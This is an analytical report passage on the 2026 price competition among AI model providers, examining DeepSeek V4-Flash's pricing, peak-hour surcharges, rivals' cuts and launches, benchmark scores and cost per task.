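Xiaomi's technical explanation resembles DeepSeek's account of V4. MiMo-V2.5 also uses sliding-window attention, and new software for storing its key-value cache cut the data moving between chip memory, ordinary memory and disks to almost a seventh. The servers could also keep nearly five times as many tokens in the cache. Improvements of this size would justify a large cut in the price of cached input, but hardly a hundredfold one, and they would not by themselves explain why Xiaomi's prices exactly matched DeepSeek's.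 Xiaomi evidently chose to match those prices, and its technical savings helped pay for the cut.

Xiaomi's decision was striking because the head of its AI models, Luo Fuli, had warned in April against blind price wars before companies had found sustainable ways to make money, according to Caixin. The company had also just reported a 43.1% fall in quarterly profit. But the cut attracted users. In the week to 1 June, MiMo-V2.5 processed 1.7 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, an American marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models. That was more than ten times the previous week's total, according to Chang's *DeepSeek V4 forces rivals to slash prices, rattling China's cloud providers*. Developers on OpenRouter can switch models by changing one line of code, so they probably react to prices faster than most business customers do.

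Alibaba relied on temporary offers. Its half-price deal on Qwen3.7-Max, its flagship model, ended in the week of 22 June. On 23 June, Alibaba replaced the deal with a discount on Qoder, its platform for coding with agents. International users got 80% off Qwen3.7-Max and 60% off the smaller Qwen3.7-Plus between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Beijing time.

Those hours are 10 a.m. to 8 p.m. in New York. Alibaba told Americans on X that "off-peak covers most of your workday". Shen (2026), in *Alibaba slashes Qwen AI model price during US working hours*, saw the offer as a calculated attempt to win American users. In China the discount covered a related tool, Qoderwork, and Alibaba suggested that customers leave agents working while they slept. Selling at a fifth of the usual price can make sense at night, when chips would otherwise be idle and each extra request costs little more than electricity. The offer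 therefore cost Alibaba much less than an 80% cut to the list price would have.

ByteDance and Tencent did less than some accounts suggest. Jiang (2026), in *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*, wrote that DeepSeek's cut had forced both to follow suit. *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (Global Times, 2026) describes more limited moves. ByteDance launched Seedance 2.0 mini, a video-generation model priced at 14 to 23 yuan per million tokens depending on the type of input. It was much cheaper than the previous version, but it is a different kind of product from V4. Tencent halved the price of all types of token for MiniMax-M3, another company's model, on its TokenHub platform. The report does not mention Tencent's own model, Hy3.

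MiniMax had launched M3 two weeks earlier, letting customers pay by the token or subscribe for $7.24 to $69.28 a month. Subscriptions bring in steady income and make prices harder to compare with DeepSeek's. Moonshot kept the list price of Kimi K2.6 but offered vouchers. A customer who prepaid at least 500 yuan could receive up to 30% extra credit, equivalent to a discount of at most 23%.

*AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) reported on 16 June that analysts expected prices to keep falling and saw two causes: falling costs and a narrowing gap in ability between the models. When competing models are about equally good, customers have little reason to pay more for one of them. The analysts also described the discounts as a land grab, in which companies gave up income to gain market share. Discounts of that kind have to end once the companies run short of money or chips, whereas low prices that come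 from falling costs can last indefinitely.

### DeepSeek's plan for peak prices

On 29 June DeepSeek emailed its API customers that it would release the official V4 models in mid-July and, from then on, double its prices from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. Beijing time. During those hours, V4-Pro's output would rise from 6 to 12 yuan per million tokens, and V4-Flash's from 2 to 4 yuan. Prices for cached and uncached input would also double. TechNode (2026) reported that the peak hours would apply every day, including weekends.

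How much more a customer paid would depend on when it used the API. The peak covered seven hours a day, so a service with constant traffic would pay 29% more. A Chinese company that used the API evenly from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. would pay 78% more, since only the two-hour lunch break fell outside the peak. In New York the peak ran from 9 p.m. to midnight and from 2 to 6 a.m., so most American office workers would never pay the peak price. Customers in western Europe would pay it for most of the morning.

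DeepSeek gave "better distribution of resources" and a more stable service as its reasons. In other words, it did not have enough chips to meet demand during the Chinese working day, and it hoped a higher price would move some of the work to other hours. Customers could save money by running jobs such as checking a large body of code overnight, which would make the service more reliable for office workers who needed answers during the day.

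The explanation is credible because DeepSeek had already blamed limited computing capacity for V4-Pro's launch price in April, and its cuts had since encouraged people to use more of that capacity. The Next Web's *DeepSeek breaks China's AI price war with peak-hour surge pricing* (2026) adds that AI chip rental prices were rising, partly because of a memory shortage. Alibaba's Qoder offer also suggests that chips were scarce during the day and idle at night. Both companies made night-time use relatively cheaper, Alibaba by lowering its night price and DeepSeek by raising its day price.

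That difference is why observers saw a retreat. DeepSeek had started the price war, its rivals were still cutting, and it was now the first to announce an increase. The increase applied during Chinese working hours, so it affected the customers that Alibaba, Xiaomi and the others were competing for. A company that wanted market share above all else would have found more chips or accepted a slower service. Jiang described the plan as a reversal, and The Next Web saw it as the first sign that the race to lower prices had limits. Time-based prices also make bills harder to predict, so rivals could now advertise a flat rate as an advantage.

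Others thought the change had more to do with how DeepSeek charged than with how much. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) compared the plan to the electricity market, where suppliers charge more when demand is high. Electricity companies do this even when their average prices are falling, so a peak price alone does not show that a price war is over. The Next Web, despite its headline, also called the plan "a small crack, not a reversal", because off-peak prices would stay the same.

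The amounts support the milder reading. Even at the doubled rate, V4-Pro would have cost half its launch price, or a twentieth for cached input. The standard session would have risen from $0.55 to $1.11 on V4-Pro and from $0.19 to $0.39 on V4-Flash. But the plan showed that DeepSeek's low prices had brought in more daytime work than it could comfortably handle. An unnamed industry insider had told Global Times in mid-June that those prices were approaching the cost of electricity alone. The insider gave no figures, but if the claim was true, DeepSeek was earning almost nothing towards the cost of its chips.

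### Prices in late July

DeepSeek did not release the official models in mid-July, so the peak prices did not begin then. Its *Change Log* (2026) lists no new V4 version between the April previews and 31 July. Some websites reported that the peak prices had begun in mid-July, but Zieminski found on 5 August that DeepSeek still said on its price page that it would adopt them "soon". They took effect later in August, with higher off-peak rates than DeepSeek had promised in June.

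DeepSeek had cut its prices in April, but Moonshot charged more for its new model. In mid-July it launched Kimi K3 at $15 per million output tokens, compared with $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for V4-Pro, according to Fortune (2026). That was 17 times the price of V4-Pro and almost four times that of Kimi K2.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same output price in April.

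Fortune placed K3 close to Anthropic's Fable models in ability, and Moonshot apparently judged that customers would pay American prices for it. Its pricing suggests that the first round of cuts had not lowered the price of every Chinese model. DeepSeek and Xiaomi competed at the bottom of the market, where customers could choose among several models of similar quality, while Moonshot and Z.ai charged more for models they considered better. The price range among Chinese models had grown so wide that K3's output cost about 54 times as much as V4-Flash's.

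American developers were also competing on price by then, and on 30 July OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) compared V4-Flash's 28 cents per million output tokens with $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. DeepSeek had charged 28 cents since 24 April, and it had not changed any of V4-Flash's prices since it cut the cached input price on 26 April.

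## The release of V4-Flash on 31 July and what was actually cut

DeepSeek put the official version of V4-Flash into public beta on Friday 31 July, about two weeks later than planned. At first the new version, V4-Flash-0731, was available only through the API. DeepSeek's app and website kept their existing models, according to TechNode, and V4-Pro did not change. On the same day, 智东西's *倒反天罡？* (2026) gave early August as the release date for the official V4-Pro.

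DeepSeek had also adapted the model to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so a developer could keep using an American agent and pay DeepSeek for the model behind it. Willison (2026), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, found the weights available as a 167-gigabyte download on the day of the release, although Artificial Analysis (2026), a San Francisco firm that tests AI models, expected them to follow within weeks. Joos (2026), in *New Deepseek Flash model matches OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna*, reported that the model came under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, so other companies could start selling it almost at once.

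### New post-training, same design

DeepSeek kept the preview's structure and size and attributed the whole improvement to a new round of post-training. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for the V4 series in fields such as mathematics, coding and agent work. Each specialist learned from examples, then generated several answers to the same question and was trained to favour those that scored better than the others. DeepSeek then merged more than ten specialists into one model by having that model generate its own answers and training it to bring each one closer to what the relevant specialist would have written.

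DeepSeek did not disclose what it changed for the July version, so outsiders can't tell whether the gains came from new data, more computing or a better method.

The gains were large in DeepSeek's own tests. The table gives some of the scores from Crusoe's copy of the model description.

| Test | What it covers | V4-Flash preview | V4-Flash-0731 | V4-Pro preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
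| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 7.3 | 54.4 | 12.8 | 58.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks carried out by typing commands to a computer | 61.8 | 82.7 | 72.1 | 85.0 |
| NL2Repo | Writing a whole code project from a description | 39.4 | 54.2 | 38.5 | 69.7 |
| Cybergym | Computer security | 38.7 | 76.7 | 52.7 | 83.1 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | Using software tools | 49.7 | 70.3 | 55.9 | 76.2 |
| AutomationBench | Automating workflows | 10.8 | 25.1 | 12.8 | 27.2 |

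DeepSeek published nine scores for V4-Flash-0731, all higher than those of the much larger V4-Pro preview and lower than those of Opus 4.8. The model was 2.3 points behind Opus on Terminal-Bench but 15.5 points behind on NL2Repo, so how close it came to the leading systems depends on the task. Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's strongest model by then.

The preview scored 61.8 on Terminal-Bench, so its 7.3 on DeepSWE seems too low to reflect its programming knowledge. It may have been able to write the code but often failed to finish long tasks. Post-training can correct that kind of failure without making the model larger.

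DeepSeek ran the public coding tests in its own agent software, DeepSeek Harness, with the model set to its highest level of reasoning. Agent software determines which tools a model can use and what information it receives about its earlier steps, so the same model can score differently in different software. DeepSeek had not yet released the Harness, so nobody else could repeat the tests exactly.

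### Independent results

Artificial Analysis ran Terminal-Bench 2.1 and measured 79%, a gain of 17 points over the preview. DeepSeek had reported 82.7 and a gain of 21 points, so the independent test confirmed most of the improvement. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* lists 82.7 among the findings of independent evaluators, but that score is DeepSeek's own. Artificial Analysis did not run DeepSWE, so its results don't confirm the most striking gain.

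The firm combines its tests into an Intelligence Index. V4-Flash-0731 scored 50, compared with 40 for the preview and 44 for V4-Pro. It tied with Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and came one point behind both OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Moonshot's Kimi K3 led the open-weight models with 57.

Roughly three quarters of the ten-point gain came from three agent tests, based on the index weights that Artificial Analysis published in June. The three tests, which make up half of the index, are Terminal-Bench, a set of banking tasks, and GDPval-AA, which covers office work in fields such as law and finance. The remaining tests, mostly of science and knowledge, rose by between zero and 12 points each, which added a little over two points to the index after weighting.

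The model's score on GDPval-AA rose from 1,189 to 1,559 Elo points. Artificial Analysis sets human performance at 1,000 on this scale, which is borrowed from chess. By the standard Elo formula, a 370-point lead means winning about 89% of direct comparisons.

Factual knowledge did not improve. Both versions answered 37% of the questions correctly in AA-Omniscience, the firm's test of knowledge. The new version declined to answer slightly more often, but it still gave wrong answers to 84% of the questions it didn't get right, or about 53% of all questions. A customer who wants facts from V4-Flash should therefore supply the documents or let it search for them.

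Arena, a website where people compare models, bases its web development ranking on developers' choices between two models' solutions to the same task. V4-Flash-0731 entered the ranking at 1,577 points, seventh overall and third among open-weight models, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. These votes don't depend on DeepSeek's agent software, but they cover only one kind of programming.

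Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt its index with harder tests. The index is now on version 5, so the score of 50, from version 4.1, is not comparable with scores from late 2026.

### Was there a price cut?

News reports described the release as both an upgrade and a price cut. Semafor's *DeepSeek releases cheaper new AI model as China’s price war intensifies* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had cut token costs by 50% and paused its plan for peak prices. Caixin's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4-Flash Model as China’s AI Race Intensifies* (2026) reported that the release further reduced API costs.

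DeepSeek's list prices did not change on 31 July. Artificial Analysis recorded the same prices for V4-Flash-0731 as for the preview, and Zieminski found them still in force on 5 August, at $0.14 for uncached input and $0.28 for output. On 14 August, the Beijing Business Daily (北京商报) also listed V4-Flash at the preview's prices of 0.02, 1 and 2 yuan in *闲时最高涨5倍 DeepSeek告别“极致性价比”* (2026).

V4-Flash-0731's prices were no lower than those customers were paying the day before. The table shows how much lower they were by several other comparisons, and the last column applies those comparisons to the standard agent session.

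| Compared with | Cached input | Uncached input | Output | Standard session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash preview on 30 July | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Peak price announced in June | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| V4-Flash preview at launch, 24 April | 90% | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| V4-Pro preview in July | 23% | 68% | 68% | 65% |
| V3.2, DeepSeek's main model until April | 90% | 50% | 33% | 66% |

Semafor's 50% figure best matches a comparison with the announced peak price. V4-Flash-0731 launched without the surcharge that DeepSeek had announced in June, so during Beijing working hours customers paid half the price they had been told to expect. If the 50% came from this comparison, Semafor counted one event twice, because it listed the cut and the delayed surcharge separately. The figure would also overstate the saving for most customers, because the surcharge was to apply for only seven hours a day.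 "Pause" also overstated the concession, because DeepSeek still planned to introduce the surcharge.

Caixin may have been referring to an earlier price. *DeepSeek V4-Flash正式版来了！AI开发者实测* (叶, 2026), a report in China's National Business Daily, compared the prices in DeepSeek's June email with those of 24 April and concluded that the official V4 models had made tokens much cheaper. Its clearest example was the cut to V4-Pro's cached input, which DeepSeek had made in April. 智东西 made the opposite mistake by using the launch price, and so listed V4-Flash's cached input at 0.2 yuan, ten times the price in force.

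Comparing V4-Flash with V3.2 also gives a 50% cut, but only for uncached input, which cost 2 yuan on V3.2 and 1 yuan on V4-Flash. That saving had also been available since April.

The version of V4-Flash released on 31 July did better than V4-Pro on agent tasks, at about a third of the price for uncached input and output. Customers who had been paying for V4-Pro's ability could cut their bills by switching, and existing V4-Flash customers got a better model at the same price. Neither change was a 50% cut in token costs, and V4-Pro probably still had more factual knowledge.

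The documents indicate that DeepSeek kept its list price unchanged, postponed a surcharge and greatly improved what customers got for the price. They don't indicate a new cut. Semafor took the supposed cut as a sign that DeepSeek was competing for market share, but an unchanged price is much weaker evidence of that than a cut would be.

Other companies did cut prices that week. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. QbitAI's *DeepSeek低价风暴打服硅谷！* (2026) reported that an American reseller, Nous Portal, was selling V4-Flash at a tenth of the usual price for seven days. Nous Portal presumably paid for the discount itself, since DeepSeek had not changed its own price.

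### What a task costs

Artificial Analysis also measures what it costs to put a model through its tests. Its method is to count the tokens of each kind that the model uses, multiply them by their prices, weight the result by each test's share of the index and divide by the number of tasks:

cost per task = weighted cost of all tokens used / number of tasks

Reuters published the results for four models on 3 August in the report carried by Gulf Times. The table adds two models about as capable as V4-Flash, with costs from *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*.

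| Model | Intelligence Index | Cost per task | Output price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash-0731 | 50 | $0.03 | $0.28 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | $0.05 | $1.20 |
| Google Gemini 3.6 Flash | 50 | $0.50 | $7.50 |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | 57 | $0.86 | $15 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | above 50 | $1.86 | $30 |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $3.15 | $50 |

Fable 5's score of 60 dates from June, when Artificial Analysis tested it with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. The claim that V4-Flash was more than 100 times cheaper than Fable 5 comes from dividing $3.15 by $0.03, which gives 105. Because the 3 cents is rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from 90 to 126. Willison read the figure on Artificial Analysis's chart as about 2.8 cents, which would make the ratio about 112.

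The gap in list prices is wider, as Fable 5's output price is 179 times as high. List price and cost per task give different gaps because a task also requires input, and because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work. The two measures can even rank models in opposite orders. GPT-5.5 cost $30 per million output tokens and Opus 4.8 cost $25, but in June Artificial Analysis measured 99 cents per task for GPT-5.5 and $1.78 for Opus 4.8.

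The same effect shrinks V4-Flash's advantage over V4-Pro. V4-Pro cost about 4 cents per task in June, only a third more than V4-Flash-0731, although its prices for uncached input and output were three times as high. V4-Flash probably used more tokens on the tests. V4-Flash-0731 used 12% fewer output tokens than the preview, 206 million compared with 234 million for the whole index. But output is a small part of an agent's bill, so this reduction would lower the cost of the standard session by less than 2%.

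GPT-5.6 Luna is the most useful comparison because its ability is almost the same. Artificial Analysis put V4-Flash's cost per task about 60% below Luna's, even after OpenAI's price cut. That doesn't quite match the 3 and 5 cents in the table, because if V4-Flash cost 2.8 cents, Luna would have to cost about 7. The standard session supports the larger gap. With the 90% discount on cached input that Artificial Analysis describes as usual in the industry, the session would cost $0.50 on Luna and $0.19 on V4-Flash, or 61% less.

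DeepSeek's 98% discount on cached input accounts for much of this. At a 90% discount, the session would have cost $0.29 on V4-Flash, 41% less than on Luna. The 3-cent figure therefore applies to DeepSeek's own API. A reseller that matches its prices for uncached input and output but discounts cached input less could be considerably more expensive for agents.

Whether a model that scores 57 or 60 is worth 29 or 105 times the cost depends on what happens when the cheaper one fails. Cost per task is an average over all tasks, including those the model gets wrong, and it leaves out the time people spend checking and fixing the work. V4-Flash saves about $3.12 per task compared with Fable 5. If an engineer costs $60 an hour, just over three extra minutes of checking would use up that saving. A company that uses V4-Flash to sort thousands of customer messages without checking each result keeps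 nearly all of it. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia quoted by Reuters, thought that many business tasks don't need the best model.

### What early users paid and what they got

Users soon posted their bills online, but some of the reported costs don't match the token prices. 鉅亨網's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash正式API上線！ Agent能力暴漲6倍 價格僅Claude 1/90* (2026), from a Taiwanese financial news site, reports that a user ran V4-Flash in Claude Code for nearly four hours. The session reportedly used about 100 million tokens, 99% of them cached, and cost less than 1 yuan. But at 0.02 yuan per million, 99 million cached tokens cost 1.98 yuan. The other million would have added at least 1 yuan, for a total of about 3 yuan, or 42 cents.

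At that cache rate, 1 yuan buys about 34 million tokens. The user may have misread the token count or checked the bill before DeepSeek had charged for everything. The mistake hardly affects the comparison with American models, since the same tokens would have cost about $54.50 on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Another story errs in the opposite direction, with a reported cost too high for its token count. *DeepSeek V4 Flash低价斩杀线背后* (大模型之家, 2026) describes using V4-Flash to repair a news-collecting program. The job reportedly took just under 217,000 tokens, 99.8% of them cached, and cost 0.88 yuan. Even if all of them had been output tokens, the most expensive kind, the job would have cost only 0.43 yuan. With that much cached input, it should have cost about 0.005 yuan. The token count probably covers only part of the work.

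A third bill is plausible. One of the two developers 叶 interviewed had V4-Flash read local files, search the web and summarise the results, which took about 510,000 tokens and cost 0.53 yuan. At list prices, 490,000 tokens of uncached input and 20,000 of output would cost exactly that. This mix is reasonable for a one-off reading task, in which the model has little earlier text to reuse. The developer paid about 35 times as much per token as the user with the four-hour session should have paid at the same list prices.

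*DeepSeek V4 Flash hailed as 'Ferrari at bicycle prices'* (Shen, 2026), a collection of reactions in China's state-run Global Times, quotes a user who spent $0.31 on a full day of difficult tasks, after spending $35 on similar work the week before with Kimi K3 and comparably priced models. The user's earlier bill was 113 times as high, but Artificial Analysis found Kimi K3 only about 29 times as expensive per task as V4-Flash. The Artificial Analysis figure is the better guide because the user did not run the same tasks twice.

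Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent, offered its users some free use of V4-Flash. QbitAI reported that Cline's bill was so low after a few days that it tripled the allowance.

Reports on quality were positive but more restrained than those on price. The developer with the 0.53-yuan bill gave the same task to V4-Flash in an agent called Hermes and to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. V4-Flash finished in about 40 seconds and Sol in 107, but Sol's result was better. The second developer ranked V4-Flash above GLM-5.2 and below GPT-5.6, which roughly matches the benchmarks.

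In the news-collecting program, V4-Flash found and fixed the fault in under three minutes, and the number of matched items rose from 1,966 to 11,020. 大模型之家 nonetheless expected it to do worse on long projects with many branches, and noted that it could not read images. The developers cited by 鉅亨網 complained that it did not always follow instructions, including the standing ones a company sets for all its users, and that it reasoned only in English.

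Results also depended on how much reasoning a user asked for. Willison tests new models by asking them to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. V4-Flash drew the bicycle in disconnected pieces at the default setting, but its drawing was much better at "high". Artificial Analysis measured both the score of 50 and the cost of 3 cents at an even higher setting, "max". A customer who kept the default setting would probably have paid less per task and got weaker results than those in the rankings.

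## How Alibaba and other rivals responded

DeepSeek's rivals announced several new models and price cuts in the days around V4-Flash's release on 31 July. Few of these can have been responses to it, because a large model takes months to build and OpenAI, which made the steepest price cut, acted before DeepSeek did.

### OpenAI's cut came first

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced the new prices on 30 July, effective immediately. The table shows input and output prices per million tokens. The old prices are calculated from the size of the cuts, and the figures for the standard agent session assume a 90% discount on cached input.

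| Model | Old price | New price | Standard session |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (cheapest) | $1.00 / $6.00 | $0.20 / $1.20 | $2.50, then $0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (mid-range) | $2.50 / $15.00 | $2.00 / $12.00 | $6.25, then $5.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (most capable) | $5.00 / $30.00 | unchanged | $12.50 |

Some Chinese reports, including 财联社's *头部大模型力拼“降价开源” 企业级AI部署有望加快* (2026), date the cut to 31 July, the day of DeepSeek's release. The time difference probably explains this, because 31 July begins in Beijing when it is 9 a.m. on 30 July in San Francisco. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, confirmed the 30 July date in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), published on 31 July, which said the cut had happened "yesterday".

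OpenAI did not mention DeepSeek. Its announcement named only one competing model, Anthropic's Fable 5, and said Luna beat it on a test of professional work at almost 99% lower cost. Chinese competition may still have influenced the price cut. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) pointed to growing pressure from cheaper open-weight models, and the V4-Flash preview had been on sale at the same low prices since April. But nothing indicates that OpenAI was reacting to the version released the next day.

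OpenAI attributed the price cuts to efficiency. It said GPT-5.6 Sol had helped rewrite the software that serves the models, which lowered serving costs by 20%, and had raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15%. Even fully compounded, these gains would reduce costs by only about 30%. That would cover Terra's price cut but not Luna's, so OpenAI either had other savings or accepted a smaller margin on Luna. It cut prices most where cheap alternatives were most plentiful and did not change the price of its best model.

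### Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max

Alibaba unveiled Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August (Alibaba, 2026). The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active for each token. It is more than eight times the size of V4-Flash and has seven times as many active parameters, though Moonshot's Kimi K3 is larger, at 2.8 trillion. Qwen3.8-Max accepts text, images and video, and can take in up to a million tokens at once.

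V4-Flash came out three days before Alibaba's model, though news reports presented the two as same-day developments. The DeepSeek news that Monday was Artificial Analysis's finding on cost per task, which Reuters reported alongside Alibaba's launch. Alibaba had already previewed Qwen3.8-Max at a Shanghai conference in July, days after Moonshot launched K3, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, another DeepLearning.AI article. Given that timing, if the model was a response to any rival, it was to Moonshot.

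Qwen3.8-Max entered Arena's text ranking in fifth place, behind four Anthropic models and ahead of every other Chinese model. It came second for images and fourth for web development, where it scored 1,667 points, 90 more than V4-Flash. Under the Elo formula, that lead means developers would prefer its work to V4-Flash's about 63% of the time.

The two models' scores were much closer on other programming tests. The table combines DeepSeek's results for V4-Flash with those that Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published for the other three models.

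| Test | Qwen3.7-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | V4-Flash-0731 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 74.5 | 86.6 | 82.7 | 88.8 |
| DeepSWE | 21.6 | 56.6 | 54.4 | 73.0 |
| NL2Repo | 47.2 | 55.9 | 54.2 | no score |
| Toolathlon-Verified | 49.7 | 72.5 | 70.3 | 74.9 |
| AutomationBench | 14.2 | 27.3 | 25.1 | 29.7 |

Qwen3.8-Max improved greatly on its predecessor but led the far smaller V4-Flash by only two to four points. Those margins are uncertain because DeepSeek used its own agent software while Alibaba mostly used Claude Code, and the two companies may have used different versions of the tests. Alibaba also said the model worked alone for 16 days and built a framework for AI agents, which the company then published.

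Independent tests of office work showed a wider gap. Qwen3.8-Max completed 51.3% of Artificial Analysis's banking tasks, the highest of any model tested, compared with 31.1% for V4-Flash. It scored 1,739 Elo points on GDPval-AA, about 180 more than V4-Flash, and would be expected to win about 74% of direct comparisons between the two. On the Intelligence Index, Qwen3.8-Max scored 58, compared with 47 for Qwen3.7-Max. V4-Flash had scored 50, but that score is not quite comparable because Artificial Analysis had apparently adjusted the index between the comparisons, in which Kimi K3's score rose from 57 to 60.

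Alibaba charged $2 per million tokens of uncached input, $0.25 for cached input and $6 for output. At those prices, the standard session would cost $4.85, or 25 times as much as on V4-Flash in July. The model's output price was 60% lower than K3's, but it used so many tokens that it cost $1.13 per benchmark task, compared with $0.86 for K3. It was better than Qwen3.7-Max, which had cost $0.54 per task, but about twice as expensive.

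Alibaba published the weights on 12 August, according to Qwen's release log. It had kept all its earlier Max models closed. The downloadable version handles only text and supports 262,144 tokens by default, a limit users can extend. The licence requires companies to seek a separate agreement if they earn more than $50 million a year from selling access to the model or from coding assistants built on it. DeepSeek's MIT licence for V4-Flash has no such limit.

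### A better model as an answer to a cheaper one

A developer that matches a rival's price competes for the same tasks and earns less on each. With a more capable model it can instead win tasks at which the cheap one often fails. A customer's expected cost for a task is

expected cost = price of the task + (chance of failure × cost of a failure)

The stronger model is therefore worth its higher price if

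cost of a failure > extra price per task / reduction in the chance of failure

Qwen3.8-Max cost $1.10 more per task than V4-Flash. It failed 20.2 percentage points less often on the banking tasks, so it would be the better buy there if each failure cost the customer more than about $5.45. On Terminal-Bench the difference was only 3.9 points, so a failure would have to cost more than $28. These thresholds are rough because the $1.10 is an average over all of Artificial Analysis's tests. V4-Flash could also make about 37 extra attempts for $1.10, which can favour it, but only where the customer can easily tell a good result from a bad one.

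Alibaba had particular reason to prefer this approach because it sells cloud computing and few customers can run a model this large themselves. At one byte per parameter, the weights would take up 2,400 gigabytes, compared with 167 for V4-Flash's download. Most users would have to rent access from Alibaba or another cloud company. Open weights let other hosts compete on price, but the licence gives Alibaba some control over the largest of them.

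For customers who cared mainly about cost, Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. The model has less than a tenth of V4-Flash's parameters but scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, about the same as GPT-5.6 Luna. It can run on a consumer computer, so someone who already owns a suitable machine pays only for electricity.

### Other Chinese developers

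Other Chinese companies mostly released models and left their existing prices alone.

| Company | Date | Move | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 27 July | Published Kimi K3's weights | No visible change |
| MiniMax | 31 July | Launched H3, a video model | A third of comparable models' prices |
| ByteDance | 31 July | Launched Seedance 2.5, a video model | No visible change for text models |
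| Z.ai | 14 August | Launched GLM-5.3 | Same as GLM-5.2 |
| Z.ai | 26 August | Launched GLM-5.3-Flash | Low list price, halved until 9 September |
| Tencent | August | No visible response | No visible change |
| Xiaomi | August | No visible response | No visible change |

Artificial Analysis measured almost the same cost per task for Kimi K3 in early and late August, which suggests that Moonshot kept its July price.

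MiniMax and ByteDance released video models, which do not compete with V4-Flash. MiniMax's H3 makes clips of up to 15 seconds with sound, according to 券商中国's *重要调整，今日生效，盘中大涨超20%，AI龙头股异动* (2026). MiniMax released the model's weights on 3 August, and several Chinese chip makers announced the same day that their hardware could run it.

Xiaomi had less reason to react than the others because it had matched DeepSeek's prices in May, and DeepSeek did not lower them on 31 July. Tencent was an investor in DeepSeek, but it is unknown whether this influenced Tencent's pricing.

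Z.ai responded more directly, with two models. GLM-5.3 has the same 753 billion parameters as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai improved it entirely through post-training, as DeepSeek had done with V4-Flash. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports a score of 60 on the Intelligence Index, level with K3 and seven points above GLM-5.2. List prices stayed at $1.40 for uncached input, $0.26 for cached input and $4.40 for output, but the cost per task rose about 55%, from $0.44 to $0.68.

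Stronger competition may still be why Z.ai, which had raised prices earlier in the year, did not charge more for a much better model. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's description of the model, reports that in the company's own tests DeepSeek's new version of V4-Pro scored 87.9 on Terminal-Bench, almost as high as GLM-5.3's 88.2.

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks so that security partners could test the model. Its score on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on well-protected software, had risen from 24.4 to 54.4. During the delay, no other company could host GLM-5.3 and undercut Z.ai, although Z.ai gave only safety as its reason.

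GLM-5.3-Flash was the clearest challenge to V4-Flash on price. It is only slightly larger than V4-Flash, with 320 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active. Z.ai first offered it anonymously as "Ox Alpha" on OpenRouter and other platforms, where it quickly became popular. APIYI (2026), a reseller that matches Z.ai's official rates, lists it at $0.15 for uncached input, $0.03 for cached input and $0.50 for output. APIYI also reports a Terminal-Bench score of 84.3 for the model, compared with the 82.7 that DeepSeek reports for V4-Flash.

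Those prices look close to V4-Flash's July rates, but cached input on GLM-5.3-Flash cost more than ten times as much. The standard session would cost $0.47 on GLM-5.3-Flash, or about $0.24 if the launch discount that Eden AI reports applied to every kind of token. The same session cost $0.19 on V4-Flash in July. By 26 August DeepSeek had raised its prices, and at the rates listed by CometAPI the session cost $0.35 off-peak and $0.70 at peak. With that discount, Z.ai's model was cheaper than V4-Flash at any hour, though it would not have been at DeepSeek's July prices.

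Z.ai published GLM-5.3-Flash's weights under the MIT licence, so other companies could sell access to the model too. OpenRouter's *GLM 5.3 Flash* (2026) shows prices of about $0.03 for input and $0.08 for output, roughly a fifth and a sixth of Z.ai's list prices.

### Google, Anthropic and other American companies

In the week before DeepSeek released V4-Flash-0731, Google launched Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of its cheaper models. It scored the same as its predecessor on the Intelligence Index but cost $0.50 per task instead of $0.59. By mid-August, Google was also selling Gemini 3.7 Flash at half price for a limited time, according to Yicai's report on the Hong Kong stock market, *港股“大模型双雄”股价下跌* (2026).

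Anthropic improved its Opus model without changing the price. Claude Opus 5's output cost $25 per million tokens, the same as the older Opus 4.8's. Yicai counted Anthropic among the companies lowering prices because Opus 5 cost half as much as Fable 5, a different model whose output cost $50 per million tokens. Opus 5 cost $2.34 per benchmark task, compared with $2.03 for Opus 4.8, and scored 63 on the Intelligence Index, the highest of the models discussed here. Axios called Anthropic the clearest holdout in the price war, a company betting that developers would pay extra for safety and precision.

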